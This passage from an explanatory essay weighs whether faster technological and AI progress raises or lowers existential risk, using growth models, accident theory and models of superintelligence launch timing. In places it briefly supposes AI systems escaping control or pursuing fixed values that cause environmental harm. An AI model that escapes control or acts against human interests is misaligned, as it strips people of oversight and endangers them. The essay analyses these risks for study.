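Other problems have to be dealt with long before they arise. Treaties take years to negotiate, and political leaders usually stay in office for years after they are chosen. The rules countries are now setting for autonomous weapons may still apply when far better weapons exist. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having everything.

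The sceptic is right that better AI would help with many of these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to help people check arguments, make forecasts, and negotiate and verify agreements. It could also make people richer, and they cite evidence that richer people spend more on safety, as Hall and Jones found for health care. The benefit depends on when officials can use the AI, so they recommend removing the rules that stop governments from using the best models. In a very fast transition, they think a head start of a few months could be enough to have a solution ready before the problem arrives.

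### A backlog with invented numbers

Suppose a society's institutions need two years to settle one major problem, such as how to control a new weapon, so they settle five per decade. At the normal rate of progress, five new problems arrive per decade, and the institutions keep up. If a century's worth of problems arrives in one decade, they face 50, and 45 are still unsettled at the end.

If AI makes the institutions three times as fast, they settle 15 and 35 are still waiting. There would be no backlog if they became ten times as fast, or if enough of the problems never needed their attention:

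| Speed of institutions | Problems settled in the decade | Problems still waiting | Share that must resolve without the institutions for no backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| 3 times as fast | 15 | 35 | 70% |
| 5 times as fast | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 10 times as fast | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Several things can reduce the number of problems. A protective technology might make a new weapon harmless before governments have agreed on any rules, or one good treaty might cover four weapons at once. Companies and citizens solve some problems without government help. Institutions can also work on problems in parallel, which counts as greater speed in this example. The backlog is not inevitable, but a threefold improvement, which would be remarkable for any parliament, is nowhere near enough by itself.

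Even a tenfold improvement has to come in time. Suppose the institutions work at normal speed for the first five years because officials can't yet use the new AI. By then 25 problems have arrived and 22.5 are waiting. The institutions would then have to work 19 times as fast as normal to deal with these and the next 25 before the decade ends.

The danger of the backlog depends more on which problems are in it than on how many there are. If each of the 35 waiting problems adds 0.02% a year to the risk of catastrophe, together they add 0.70% a year, more than twice the invented society's initial total risk. If 34 of them are harmless disputes, the backlog adds almost nothing. A society that can recognise the few deadly problems and deal with those first can tolerate a long backlog.

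Learning from small failures, as Wildavsky proposed, also takes time. A country that has a minor accident with one technology needs a few years to understand the accident and change its rules. If the next ten technologies arrive during those years, people may repeat the mistake before they have learned from it.

### Accidents in complicated systems

Greater capability also makes people depend on more complicated systems. Wildavsky refused to accept the Three Mile Island accident as evidence against him, but the sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic after it. He argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however careful the operators are.

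Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarises the ordinary bad morning that opens Perrow's book. A coffee pot cracks, somebody locks the car keys inside, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the bus drivers are on strike, so there is no way to get to a job interview. Each failure is trivial and had a backup. Perrow blames how the failures combined, not any one of them.

Perrow thinks two properties make system accidents likely. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a discussion of an aviation case, explains them. *Interactive complexity* is how complicated the connections between the parts are. When it is high, operators can't foresee every way small failures might combine. *Tight coupling* means that events in one part easily affect others, so a failure can spread before anyone understands it. A nuclear power plant has both properties.

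Adding alarms and safeguards, the usual remedy, also adds parts that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A protective capability can therefore reduce one hazard while adding another, even if nobody misuses it. Likewise, if a society uses similar AI systems to run its power grid, hospitals and banks, one fault could affect all of them at once.

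The *fragile world hypothesis* extends this to whole civilisations. According to the forum page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, it holds that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain eventually. Unlike Bostrom's argument, it doesn't require anyone to invent a black ball.

Later disasters made Perrow's theory popular. According to MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill all confirmed his warnings. But a list of disasters is weak evidence, because investigators can find several failures that combined in almost any large accident. A better test would compare complex, tightly coupled systems with simpler ones over the same number of years, including those where nothing went wrong.

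Commercial flying is complex and tightly coupled, but it has become much safer since 1984. Cases like this support high-reliability theory, a rival to Perrow's, which holds that well-run organisations can operate dangerous systems for long periods with very few accidents. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note by the US agency for healthcare research, reports that writers on health care cite this theory more often than Perrow's. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, concludes that better incentives and competent management could make many such systems safer, even if they can't eliminate accidents. He also finds Perrow's 1999 analysis of the Y2K computer bug slightly overblown in hindsight, though companies and governments had spent years fixing their software by then.

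Both theories can be right about different systems. Airlines became safe over decades as investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed the causes. People can't learn this way from a system whose first serious accident is a global catastrophe, or from one that engineers replace every few months. Perrow's pessimism is most convincing for such systems.

### Taking more risks because of protection

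Protection may also make people less careful. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices that the US government required in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced deaths, partly because better-protected drivers took more risks. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians were killed and non-fatal accidents increased.

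Later evidence suggests this effect is much smaller, at least for seat belts. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states over time. They found that wearing seat belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

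Compensation might be stronger when other people bear the danger. A careless driver risks dying too, but a company that releases a risky AI system because it trusts its safeguards imposes most of the danger on everyone else. A government that trusts its vaccines might allow more dangerous research on viruses. We can't tell from the road studies or Peltzman's theory how large these effects would be.

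Strong protection is harder to cancel out than weak protection. If a safeguard halves the danger of each risky act, people have to take twice as many risks to cancel the benefit. If it removes 90% of the danger, they have to take ten times as many. The engineers had estimated that car safety devices remove 20% of the danger, which a 25% increase in dangerous driving would cancel out.

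## Does faster technological growth raise or lower total risk?

Faster growth brings forward both the wealth that protects people and the discoveries that endanger them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, tried to calculate the net effect in a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In a joint version from December 2024, he and the economist Philip Trammell argue that anyone who cares about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to develop faster, even if this makes the coming decades more dangerous.

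"Existential Risk and Growth" suggests that we may be living through a "time of perils", an idea Carl Sagan popularized in the 1990s. In such a time, people can already destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to make large sacrifices for safety.

### Hurrying through a dangerous stage

The simplest version of the model has no safety policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and only the balance between its dangers and its protections matters. One can add up cumulative risk year by year, or level by level:

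$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

Here $\delta$ is the hazard rate, $A$ the level of technology and $\dot A$ the speed at which technology advances at that level. The second integral multiplies the hazard at each level by the time people spend there. As long as technology keeps advancing, people pass through each level once, so faster growth changes only how long they stay. Crossing a range of levels twice as fast halves the risk incurred in that range.

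Suppose a society faces a hazard of 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.5% a year for 40 years, and then a safer age that adds 0.05 to its cumulative risk. The total is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.30, which gives a 74% chance of survival. If the dangerous stage takes 20 years instead of 40, the chance rises to 82%. Shortening only the first stage, from 50 years to 25, raises it to 76%. But people living in year 30 would then think that speeding up had been a mistake, because they would face 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%. In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a possible "illusion of risky growth".

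If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, so faster growth can't raise the total risk. Permanently faster growth might make survival possible. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology improves by the same amount each year, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is still certain. If technology improves by 2% each year, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%.

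Permanent stagnation makes eventual catastrophe certain in this model, because the hazard never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and other dangers again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

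A temporary boom, in which technology rises above its usual path and then falls back, differs from an acceleration because it saves people no time. It only exposes them for a while to the hazards of more advanced technology, which may be greater or smaller than those they would otherwise have faced.

Bostrom made the basic point informally in *Superintelligence*, as did the philosopher Toby Ord in 2024. The arithmetic is sound, but it gives no reason to think the hazard will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up is a gamble that this trend will reverse.

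### Why the hazard might rise and then fall

In the second version of the model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The planner can ban dangerous methods of production or pay for services such as pandemic detection. If $A$ is now the most that people could consume with current technology and $x$ is the share they keep, they consume $C = Ax$, and the hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^\alpha x^\beta.$$

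The constant $\bar\delta$ scales the overall hazard. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and $\beta$ measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, as in the simulation below. If technology doubles and people consume the same share, the hazard doubles. If they consume the same amount as before and spend the entire gain on safety, $x$ and the hazard both halve. If they cut the share they consume by 29%, the hazard stays the same and consumption still grows by 41%.

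This works only if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Otherwise people could not lower the hazard even by spending everything they gain from new technology on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that $\beta$ is larger, but they have no measurements of either number. They chose the values in the simulation partly to make the graph clear. Both numbers may also change over time. Safety measures might be weak today and strong later, or the reverse.

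The planner spends nothing on safety at first, because people are still poor enough to want more consumption badly and the future they would be protecting is less valuable to them than it will be when they are richer. So the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they care less about another purchase and more about staying alive, as in Hall and Jones's explanation of health spending. At some point the planner starts spending on safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting hump an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. The curve doesn't require a planner who cares much about the distant future. The one in their simulation discounts wellbeing by 2% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts about 14% as much as one today.

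How far the hazard falls depends on how quickly people tire of consumption, which economists measure with a number called $\gamma$ (gamma). One more unit of consumption is worth $C^{-\gamma}$. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra unit falls to half if $\gamma$ is 1, and to a quarter if $\gamma$ is 2, as in the formula from Hall and Jones. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the best policy satisfies

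$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v,$$

where $v$ is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is what people gain per percentage increase in consumption, and the right side is what they lose through the higher hazard.

If $\gamma$ is above 1, the wellbeing of a year has an upper limit, so $v$ eventually levels off. The left side keeps shrinking as people get richer, so the hazard has to shrink too. Eventually, the hazard halves each time consumption doubles if $\gamma = 2$, or each time it quadruples if $\gamma = 1.5$.

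If $\gamma$ is below 1, wellbeing can grow without limit, and $v$ grows as fast as the gain from consumption. The planner then tolerates a constant hazard forever, and survival is impossible. If $\gamma$ equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to $1/t$, still too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set $\gamma$ to 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. But economists estimate $\gamma$ from the choices of people at roughly today's incomes, and applying it to people many times richer is a large extrapolation.

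If $\gamma$ is below 1, growth can shorten humanity's expected future. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and the other numbers from the simulation, the planner eventually accepts a hazard of 0.5% a year, which means an average wait of 200 years until catastrophe. A world that had stopped developing in 1949, when the simulation starts, would face a hazard of 0.024% a year, or an average wait of more than 4,000 years.

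### What the simulation shows

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and year 75 is the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rises for about another 25 years, to nearly 0.2%, and then falls. The chance that no catastrophe ever happens from the present onward is about 65%.

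This corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, of which only about 0.03 comes before the hazard peaks. The rest builds up during the decline because, with these numbers, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year. People also have to give up a growing share of what they could consume. In the long run, technology grows by 2% a year but consumption by only 0.8%, so the share they keep shrinks by 1.2% a year. After a century at that rate, it is less than a third of what it was at the start.

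The model is therefore a poor argument against regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth makes people safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. They distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose criticism of AI regulation could be read as claiming that people should never sacrifice much consumption for safety.

Suppose that technology now jumps ten years ahead. The hazard immediately rises from 0.10% to 0.12% a year, but people skip ten years of exposure, which reduces cumulative risk by

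$$0.001 \int_0^{10} e^{0.02t}\,dt \approx 0.011.$$

The chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65% to 65.7%. This benefit is small, and no government could bring about the jump needed to produce it. A safety programme that halved the hazard for 20 years without slowing growth would add about 0.8 points. A ten-year standstill would lower the chance of survival by a little over 0.6 points.

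Acceleration has a second benefit in the model. A planner who expects faster growth values the future more and protects it more carefully, so the hazard falls even before anyone gets richer. Very slow growth can make survival impossible. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, survival would require growth faster than the fifth power, given the numbers used in the simulation.

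### When safety follows the calendar

In both versions of the model, faster technology also brings safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. Safety improves on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology, and the hazard rate is

$$\delta = \frac{A}{(1+t)^2}.$$

Suppose technology grows as $A = (1+t)^{0.5}$. Cumulative risk is then the integral of $(1+t)^{-1.5}$, which is 2, so the chance of survival is about 13.5%. If technology grows as $A = (1+t)^{1.5}$ instead, the integral of $(1+t)^{-0.5}$ grows without limit and survival is impossible. The two paths separate quickly (the units of time are arbitrary):

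| Time | Survival so far, slower growth | Survival so far, faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 8 | 26% | 2% |
| 99 | 17% | practically zero |
| Forever | 13.5% | zero |

The same thing can happen with ordinary growth rates. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, technology raises it by 2% of its value each year, and safety measures lower it by 3%. The hazard then falls by about 1% a year, so cumulative risk is 0.1 and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 90%. If technology instead raises the hazard by 2.5% a year while safety measures still lower it by 3%, that chance falls to 82%. If technology raises it by 3%, the hazard stops falling and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

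Whether faster technological growth lowers total risk depends on what produces safety. If researchers produce it with the same tools that advance everything else, it arrives sooner when growth speeds up, but if it depends on treaties, elections and experience that accumulates slowly, it might not. In most cases it probably depends on both.

### When the danger comes from discovery itself

Bostrom's urn suggests another reason why hurrying might not help. If the danger comes from drawing each new ball rather than from living with those already drawn, drawing faster doesn't lower the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this transition risk by making the hazard proportional to $\dot A^\zeta$, the speed of technological development raised to a power. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) measures how much more dangerous it is to make discoveries at the same time than one after another.

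If people develop the same technologies twice as fast, they finish in half the time, but the risk in each year changes too. Without any safety policy, the results are:

| $\zeta$ | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 29% lower |
| 1 | doubled | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 41% higher |
| 2 | quadrupled | doubled |

If $\zeta$ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk give a 90% chance of survival, whether researchers do them in ten years or a hundred. Acceleration lowers total risk if $\zeta$ is below 1 and raises it if $\zeta$ is above 1, which could happen if researchers have no time to learn from one experiment before they start the next.

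A planner who responds to the danger can make acceleration safer. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if $\zeta$ is below $1 + \beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 in the simulation. Faster growth makes the planner more careful, and in the model a single sacrifice for safety protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses offers this kind of shared protection, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the benefit.

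The higher limit also applies only after the planner starts spending on safety, which happens about 25 years from now in the simulation. Until then, the limit is still 1. The sudden start is a by-product of the simple formula, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a small change would let the planner spend something from the beginning. Even so, their most reassuring result about transition risk applies to a society that already takes safety seriously.

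If all risk comes from new discoveries, stopping technological growth altogether is the safest policy, because it prevents later experiments, while slowing down only delays them.

### The revision of December 2025

In December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that a general acceleration usually lowers total risk, unless policy fails badly or the acceleration is itself dangerous enough. In their revision a year later, they look for the growth rate that minimises risk and find that it is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, people don't have to choose between consumption and survival.

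2PM's business article *Strategy* (2026) discusses the revision and quotes its treatment of transition risk. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth raises transition risk while lowering state risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero if there is any state risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society needs 100 years at 2% growth to get through a dangerous stage of technological development. State risk is 0.10% a year at any growth rate. Transition risk is also 0.10% a year at 2% growth, but it quadruples when growth doubles.

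| Growth rate | Years to cross | State risk | Transition risk | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 65% |
| 1% | 200 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% |
| 2% | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 82% |
| 4% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 8% | 25 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 65% |

The safest growth rate in this example is 2%, and halving it raises total risk as much as doubling it. But if transition risk at 2% growth were 25 times as large as state risk, the safest rate would be 0.4%. The safest rate can therefore be positive but much slower than today's, and people who agree with the revised model may still disagree about whether to speed up.

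### When should a society stop?

Charles Jones, who worked with Hall on health spending, reaches more cautious conclusions from similar assumptions about what people want. His *Life and Growth* (2016) treats technological development as Russian roulette, in which each step carries some chance of catastrophe, and *The AI Dilemma* (2024) does the same for AI. Both models include only transition risk and correspond to $\zeta = 1$, so speed doesn't affect total risk and the question is when to stop development.

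In a simplified version of the AI model, the risk people should accept depends heavily on $\gamma$. Suppose AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and they can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because a 1% risk of extinction then cancels out the benefit of becoming 10% richer. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption at the start and $\gamma$ is 1, they stop after 40 years, 55 times as rich, having accepted a total risk of 33%. If $\gamma$ is 2, they stop after about four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a total risk of 4.4%.

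A high $\gamma$ therefore leads rich people to buy enough safety to survive in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but in Jones's model it means they should give up further wealth from AI. The conclusions differ because people in Jones's model are safe once they give up that wealth. In a passage that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that stagnation is safe only if existing technology poses no such risks.

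According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods do. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, but could live another 80 with AI, might accept almost a 50% risk of death if they cared only about their own lifespan. Taking that risk would also endanger everyone else's future.

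Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) asks whether faster progress is good even apart from its effect on risk. If every achievement arrived a year earlier but humanity still ended on a fixed date, such as in an unstoppable asteroid impact, people would gain an extra year at the highest level of progress they ever reach. If faster progress also brought the end forward by a year, they would gain nothing in the long run. The catastrophe also comes earlier in Jones's roulette with no stopping point. Ord thinks we know too little about which case applies to us to be confident that general progress is good for the long-term future.

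Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what might happen if AI systems made the important decisions. They accept that an economy under human control would probably spend more on safety as the danger grew, unless something such as poor coordination prevented it. But developers might fix an AI system's values before anyone realised that rising consumption was increasing the risk. The system might then underestimate the danger and do nothing while its activities damaged the environment people need.

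Growiec and Prettner also consider a gradual loss of human influence, which would be an existential catastrophe without anyone dying at a particular moment. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh reports that under some of their assumptions, a typical person would prefer that nobody developed such AI.

### Who is the planner?

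No one chooses safety policy for the whole world. If states could make such decisions jointly, they probably wouldn't keep thousands of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman criticised the early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* for treating safety policy as a global collective decision. In the forum discussion of the paper, one reader endorses his criticism, and another worries more about competition between states than about low spending on safety.

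Suppose ten equal countries choose their safety policies separately, and each considers only the harm to its own people, a tenth of the total. By a rough estimate from the simulation's numbers, they would start spending on safety about 80 years later than a single planner would. The hazard would peak at about 0.9% a year, and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to about 10%.

A leap forward in technology would still help slightly, because all ten countries would become safe sooner. Poor coordination therefore doesn't by itself make acceleration harmful. Acceleration could be harmful if countries competed harder as technology sped up, for example if governments dropped precautions because a rival was about to overtake them. In this example, a joint policy would raise the chance of survival by about 55 percentage points, while a ten-year leap would raise it by less than one. Anyone who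 believes the model therefore has much more reason to work on international agreements than on faster growth.

Actual spending also seems far below optimal. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of efforts that also serve other purposes. Still, Leigh cites a later calculation by Jones that would justify spending more than 8% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, even if people cared only about themselves.

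According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's early model the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that it ties risk to consumption. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, and consuming less might not reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version answers him, because it makes the hazard depend directly on technology. This answers only part of the objection, because they still assume that spending on safety can reduce danger faster than technology creates it.

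### Speeding up everything at once

The results about acceleration also assume that every technology speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that developing vaccines faster while discouraging tools for engineering viruses might reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that a few years' head start for safety technology could be quite valuable if powerful AI arrives soon.

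Leigh argues that modern economies may be better at producing dangerous capabilities than the safeguards to control them, partly because a company's safeguards also benefit its rivals. AI could worsen this imbalance if it speeds up commercial research more than safety research, or laboratory work more than legislation. It could reduce the imbalance if it helps safety researchers more than others.

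### Is AI a stage or a step?

*Faster, please!* argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. This is right if the danger depends on how long each step lasts, as it would if criminals could misuse an existing AI system at any time. But going faster doesn't reduce a risk that comes from introducing each new system. If each one has a 1% chance of escaping control as soon as its developers switch it on, ten steps carry the same risk however long they take.

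In the discussion of the early draft, one reader estimated how much risk would remain if growth stopped immediately. The reader started from Ord's estimate of a 19% chance of a human-caused existential catastrophe within a century. Subtracting the risk from AI that acts against human wishes, the risk from unforeseen technologies and some of the risk from engineered pandemics left 0.3% to 4%. A reply pointed out that most of the 19% comes from technologies that don't exist yet. The hazard today might be only about 1% per century, mostly from existing dangers such as nuclear weapons and an unstable climate, and halting growth might reduce it to 0.8%.

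By all of these guesses, the present is fairly safe compared with the future. At 1% per century, a world that stood still would take about 2,100 years to build up as much risk as Ord expects in the next hundred. A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that stagnation might be better if the coming peak in risk is high enough. Permanent stagnation would still end in catastrophe, so it makes sense only for someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years or so. A pause is easier to defend if people use the time to lower the peak.

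It is uncertain whether faster technological growth raises or lowers total risk. Readers of the draft mentioned two arguments for going slower, by the AI researchers Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wei Dai thinks safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth would give it more time to catch up. Yudkowsky thinks adding researchers and computing power helps unsafe projects more than safe ones. One reply was that safety depends on how much work people put into it, and that a poor and reckless society might waste the extra years.

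In the simulation, a ten-year pause lowers the chance of survival by a little over 0.6 percentage points at today's assumed hazard. If AI carries a one-off risk of 10%, ten years of research would have to reduce it only to about 9% to make up for that loss, but if the risk is 0.5%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

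## Should superintelligence come before other dangerous technologies?

A general pause delays protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Some writers think the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace. If people had a superintelligence that did what they wanted, they could use it to prevent wars, stop engineered viruses and deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Few other dangerous technologies would help nearly as much with the risks of superintelligence. So if superintelligence is coming anyway, perhaps it should come first.

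### The argument from order

In his 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He argues that which technology should come first depends on whether each would help people deal with the other, and much less on how dangerous each is. In his view, a well-behaved superintelligence would help a great deal with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology wouldn't help anyone make an AI well-behaved, and the very fast computers it made possible would let people build AI with less understanding of how it works.

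Yudkowsky wrote that "a success on Friendly AI should help solve nearly any other problem". Friendly AI is his name for AI that reliably acts for people's benefit.

Suppose nanotechnology carries a 5% risk of ending civilisation and superintelligence a 10% risk (both numbers are invented). If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks in full and have an 85.5% chance of surviving. If superintelligence comes first and removes nine tenths of the danger from nanotechnology, the chance rises to about 89.6%. But if nanotechnology comes first, people might use the extra years before superintelligence for alignment research. If that cut the risk from superintelligence below about 5.7%, it would be better to have nanotechnology first. Yudkowsky's preference for superintelligence first applies only if all else is equal, and the time available for research usually differs between the two orders.

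Bostrom made a similar case in chapter 14 of his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the book, he wrote that natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics "would be virtually eliminated". Natural causes are very unlikely to wipe out humanity in any given century, so that benefit is small, and most of the value would have to come from reducing the hazards that people create.

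*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's discussion of the same chapter, reports that Bostrom thought the state risks of the present were low compared with the step risk of AI. It would then be reasonable to accept a few more decades of ordinary danger for a safer transition, so he did not conclude that people should hurry. However, he already thought that people who care only about those now alive have a reason to prefer speed.

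The reading group also discussed an unusual objection to his view of the risks. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations spreading through space, so something may stop most of them, and it may still lie ahead of us. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers would probably spread through space itself and be just as visible. Whatever stops civilisations is therefore probably something else, and may well strike before they build superintelligence. If so, the years before superintelligence are more dangerous than they look. This is weak evidence, because life might be rare, philosophers disagree about how to reason from our own existence, and an AI might kill its makers without spreading through space.

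Even if one order is clearly better, people may not be able to choose it. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguishes between local strategies, which a single well-funded project can carry out, and strategies that need most people or everyone to cooperate. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, while slowing down a bad one needs a majority. Stopping one altogether usually takes what he calls "an impossible unanimous strategy".

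A local project can also fail through its own researchers' mistakes. In the draft, Yudkowsky mainly warns about researchers who assemble an AI from parts that happen to work, without understanding how, but still believe it will be friendly. He thought researchers who knew they didn't know how to build a friendly AI were much less dangerous. The argument that superintelligence should come first could make such misplaced confidence more likely, because it gives people a strong reason to want their AI to be ready.

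### How long to wait

Superintelligence could be delayed and still come before nanotechnology. Each year of alignment research might make it safer, but during that year people still face everything it could have prevented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises Binder's (2021) very simple model of this trade-off.

Let $P$ be the probability that launching a superintelligence ends in catastrophe. It starts at $P_0$ and falls at the rate $r$ as research continues. Meanwhile, all other dangers add up to a constant hazard rate $m$, which a successful launch removes for good. If people launch at time $t$, their chance of long-term survival is

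$$S(t) = e^{-mt}\left(1 - P_0 e^{-rt}\right).$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of $rP$, but it also exposes people to the hazard $m$, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. The cost of waiting is therefore $m(1-P)$. Survival is most likely if people launch when the two are equal, which happens at

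$$P = \frac{m}{m+r}.$$

To see what this implies, take an invented launch risk of 20% that falls at a rate of 10% a year:

| Hazard from everything else, per year | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.3% | 2.9% | 19 years | 92% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80% |

Slower research lengthens the best wait, up to a point. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 9 years if the launch risk falls at 50% a year, because the work is soon done. It is 30 years if the risk falls at 10% a year, and 79 years at 1%. Below about 0.4% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because research achieves too little to justify any delay.

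Binder's model also implies that people should eventually launch even a very dangerous superintelligence. A constant hazard is certain to kill them in the end, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. This no longer follows if they can lower the hazard in other ways, such as by spending on safety, as they do in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model.

Those who decide when to launch may also face greater danger than humanity as a whole. Suppose the true hazard to humanity is 0.1% a year, but a government sees a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it. The government would launch after 8 years at a 9% risk, instead of after 30 years at a 1% risk, and humanity's chance of survival would fall from 96% to about 90%. Binder feared that publishing a new safety technique could make launching attractive to such a government while it was still too dangerous for everyone else.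 In the basic model the technique still helps, because the government would have launched at a 9% risk anyway. It does harm only if the extra years of waiting without it would have brought something better, such as a treaty.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses the same kind of model but counts a much larger hazard, the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day from causes other than AI. Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas these deaths continue if no one builds superintelligence. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during an operation but will certainly die soon without one.

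In the simplest version, people can launch a superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. A successful launch would give everyone medicine that keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07% a year, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If $x$ is the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

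$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

so $x$ can be as high as 97%.

The threshold depends less on the exact figure of 1,400 years than on the assumption that people stop ageing. It would still be 90% if the figure were 400 years, but only 33% if a successful launch added just 20 years to the average life.

The threshold for acceptable risk also depends on how much people value years of life in the distant future. Bostrom's "medium" assumption is that they value each later year 3% less than the one before. By the formula in his appendix, the threshold then falls from 97% to a still extraordinarily high 44%, even if everyone still expects to live for 1,400 years. If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the threshold rises to 72%.

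### Counting ordinary deaths

Bostrom's timing model works the same way as Binder's. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant hazard $m_0$ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the hazard falls to $m_1$, which is 1/1,400, or 0.07%. From the formula in the appendix, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

$$P = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

If $m_1$ were zero, this would be Binder's formula. With a launch risk of 20% that falls at 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is three and a half months. With a human extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait was 30 years. Both cases assume the same launch risk and the same rate of research progress, so the only important difference is that Bostrom's hazard includes deaths from heart attacks, cancer and old age.

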